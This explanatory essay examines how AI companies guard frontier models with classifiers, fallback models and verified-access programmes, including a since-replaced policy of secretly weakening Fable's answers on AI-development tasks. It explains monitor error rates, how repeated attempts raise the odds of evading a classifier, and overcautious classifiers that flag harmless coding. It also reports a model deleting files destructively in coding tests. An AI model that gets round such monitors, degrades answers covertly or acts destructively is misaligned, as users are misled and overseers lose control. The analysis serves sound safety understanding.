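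The cybersecurity limits at first became tighter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier, which also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

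Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity interventions in the company's coding tool fell by about 60 percent per session with Fable 5.1, the September version. Part of the drop came from Anthropic now allowing Fable to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable.

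### What still falls back, and who gets wider access

The same four limits apply to the current version, Fable 5.2:

| Subject | What Fable still won't do | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive work, such as writing exploits, and some dual-use work, such as penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology | Dual-use research, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
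| AI development | A narrow set of tasks, such as building infrastructure to train frontier models | Opus 5 answers |
| The model's own reasoning | Reveal it to someone trying to extract it, for example to train a competing model | The app blocks the request |

Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. Life science organisations can instead apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, and security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Those who pass get models with looser limits in their own field, while the other safeguards stay on. The biology programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, offers Mythos 5.1. When Fable 5.1 came out, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

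The biology programme is unusual because it lifts a restriction without requiring the model to become safer. Waymo, for example, has to show that its cars have improved before they can return to California's freeways. A laboratory that joins the programme has to show only that it is a real laboratory with a legitimate purpose. The model is as capable of harm as before, but the company has reason to think that these users are less likely to cause any. China's first Level 3 permits similarly allowed only designated fleet operators to use the cars.

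Verifying users makes sense when the danger depends on their intentions, which a classifier can't determine from a single request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The request could be worded the same way whether that person wants to fix the code or attack a system that runs it.

A verified account can still be stolen, and an employee of a respectable company can misuse one. Application procedures also favour large organisations over students and independent researchers, some of whom do important security work. Continued monitoring after approval helps with theft and misuse, but it doesn't help people who can't get approved.

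### The restriction that users couldn't see

Fable also launched with a restriction that limited its help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, the 319-page safety document released with the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under the policy it described, Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by modifying the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

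Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If 0.1 percent of organisations sent 0.1 percent of the traffic, about 30 percent of their requests would have received weakened answers. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers tend to send more traffic than the average organisation.

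Researchers objected within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the restriction strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

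Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests now fall back to Opus with a notice, as flagged biology requests do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers the limit legitimate but hiding it a serious mistake. He seems right about the hiding, but the change doesn't answer Howard's objection, because a visible restriction still gives Anthropic an advantage over the people it restricts.

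Users need to know which model answered so they can judge how carefully to check the answer. An engineer who asks for help with a training method and unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may drop a good idea when the method fails. If she had seen a notice, she could have tried another model or reported a mistake. Hidden errors are also harder for the company to correct because nobody knows to complain about them.

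The harm also extends beyond the 0.03 percent. Once users know that a model may secretly give weaker answers, any of them can wonder whether a poor answer reflects a real limitation or a deliberate one. The pilots of Air France 447 had a related problem, because their displays showed the effects of the degraded mode but not its cause.

A notice helps people who are trying to evade a restriction, because they learn from it that an attempt has failed. But the company can review or suspend the accounts of people who try repeatedly, without misleading anyone else.

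### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI had used a weaker model as a fallback four months earlier, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached OpenAI's "High" level of hacking ability, but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

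A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about cybersecurity. If so, a slower AI monitor assessed how risky it was, and OpenAI sent some of the high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar two-stage check in Anthropic's Opus 5, where a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. Using two stages saves money because the expensive monitor runs on only a fraction of the traffic.

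OpenAI published error rates for its slower monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples:

| What the monitor judged | Share of risky examples it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 78% | 37% |
| The model's answers | 89% | 24% |

In this test, roughly two in three flagged prompts and three in four flagged answers were false alarms. These rates could be higher or lower in ordinary use. Most ordinary requests are easier to judge, but risky requests are much rarer than in the test, which raises the proportion of false alarms, as it does for a car's monitor.

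OpenAI switched flagged users to a weaker model, mainly by restricting whole accounts rather than single requests. An account-level limit can catch someone who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking questions, but it also gives a flagged user the weaker model for unrelated work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. Users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity.

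Some early rerouting may have been hard to notice. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice, and the other apps were due to follow within days. Developers could see which model had responded in their request logs. This looks more like unfinished software than a policy of concealment, but the effect on users who saw no notice would have been the same.

With its later models, OpenAI mostly asks the user or refuses the request instead of switching to a weaker model. For GPT-5.6, it holds a flagged request for an extra check, then either shows the answer or blocks it. The app may offer a retry on the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, but it doesn't switch silently. If an account has many recent flags, OpenAI may run the extra check on every request from that account to the stronger versions.

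OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a stricter response for the company's specialist models. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, the software returns an error, and OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access from a user or a whole organisation. Users need separate approval for each access tier, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Asking the user to choose prevents anyone from mistaking Luna's answer for the stronger model's, but it only works if someone is there to respond. A coding job left running overnight may stop at midnight and wait until morning for an answer.

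### How far does the comparison with vehicles go?

Fable has the main parts of a run-time assurance system, with classifiers as the monitor and Opus as the fallback. Its safety margin works much like the trigger threshold on an aircraft, which engineers set inside the true limit. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless and lets through only those that look clearly safe. It made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

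An aircraft's backup takes over because engineers have verified it, but nobody has shown that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answers correctly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This protects the public from misuse, but if the classifier flags a doctor's legitimate question by mistake, the doctor gets an answer from a less capable model, which is more likely to be wrong.

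A fallback model of this kind can become too capable for the role. Under the system card, flagged requests would go to the most recent Opus model. But Opus 5.5 was so capable in biology that it needed similar classifiers of its own. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it now passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5 and risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. This is a cascade like the one for car platoons, except that the next step depends on the subject. Each time the company improves a fallback model, it must recheck that the model is weak enough to serve as one.

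Monitoring a model is also harder than monitoring a car, because some people deliberately try to evade the monitor. If a classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic would understate this risk, because attackers choose the requests most likely to be missed.

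Companies watch for patterns over time. Anthropic at first required 30 days of data retention for all use of Fable, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, which makes large-scale probing more expensive.

Anthropic tested the whole arrangement, including the switch and the fallback, as well as its parts. In about 440 investigations per model, an AI investigator tried to get Fable, Opus 4.8 and an older model to help with misuse while their production classifiers were running. Fable fell back to Opus in more than half of the conversations and was less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8. This evidence is useful but limited, because the investigator could take only 50 actions each time and a determined attacker could keep going for months.

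Outsiders can check little of this. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the Mythos 5.1 system card, points out that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, though outside groups had reviewed other kinds of risk. Anthropic gathers most of the evidence, sets most of the limits and decides when to relax them, much as Waymo does with its freeway pause outside California.

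These fallbacks also do little about malfunction, the main concern with vehicles. In coding tests designed to provoke destructive behaviour, such as deleting files without permission, Mythos 5 did more damage than Opus 4.8. Such behaviour was rare, but falling back to Opus might have helped. The classifiers wouldn't trigger that fallback, because they detect risky subjects, and an agent can delete the wrong database during an ordinary job.

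### Switching models halfway through a task

A switch matters more when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents read a lot, and anything they read can trigger a classifier. If each item has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a chat that involves 20 items has a 2 percent chance of an unnecessary switch, while an agent that reads 500 files has a 39 percent chance. Long sessions can therefore be interrupted often even when the average rate of unnecessary switches across all sessions is low.

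Long, complex tasks also lose the most from a switch to the fallback model, which has to continue a job that another model planned. Anthropic reports that Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task.

Published benchmark results give some idea of how much safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic ran OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an agent can operate a computer, with the production safeguards on. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. In the company's other benchmarks, an Opus model took over and completed the flagged tasks. The results don't show how well Opus picks up a half-finished job, or what state the interrupted jobs were in.

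A half-finished task can be the main danger. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database and has copied 6,000 of 10,000 when a classifier flags the text of a customer's complaint. If the agent stops, some orders may go to the old database and some to the new one. If a weaker model takes over, it may misunderstand the plan and copy the first 6,000 again. Either model might have done the whole job safely alone, but switching partway adds risk, just as a car can be safe in each of two modes but unsafe while changing between them.

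OpenAI warns that an error can arrive in the middle of a streamed response. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, it advises developers to check each proposed action against what the user has authorised, pause high-risk changes until a person approves them, keep logs, and block the action if the check is unavailable. These precautions limit the harm an agent can do, but blocking an action doesn't repair a job that is already half done.

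Database transactions, long used in software engineering, offer a better precedent for that. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all get undone. An agent could similarly copy the customer records into a separate database and switch the shop over only after checking all 10,000. If a classifier interrupted it at 6,000, the shop would still be running on the old database, and a person or a weaker model could continue from the log or delete the copy.

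Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. The developer could run the classifiers on the material before the agent begins, and have the agent leave irreversible steps until last. If the agent is interrupted anyway after sending half the emails, the safest fallback is probably to stop and give a person the list of who has received one.
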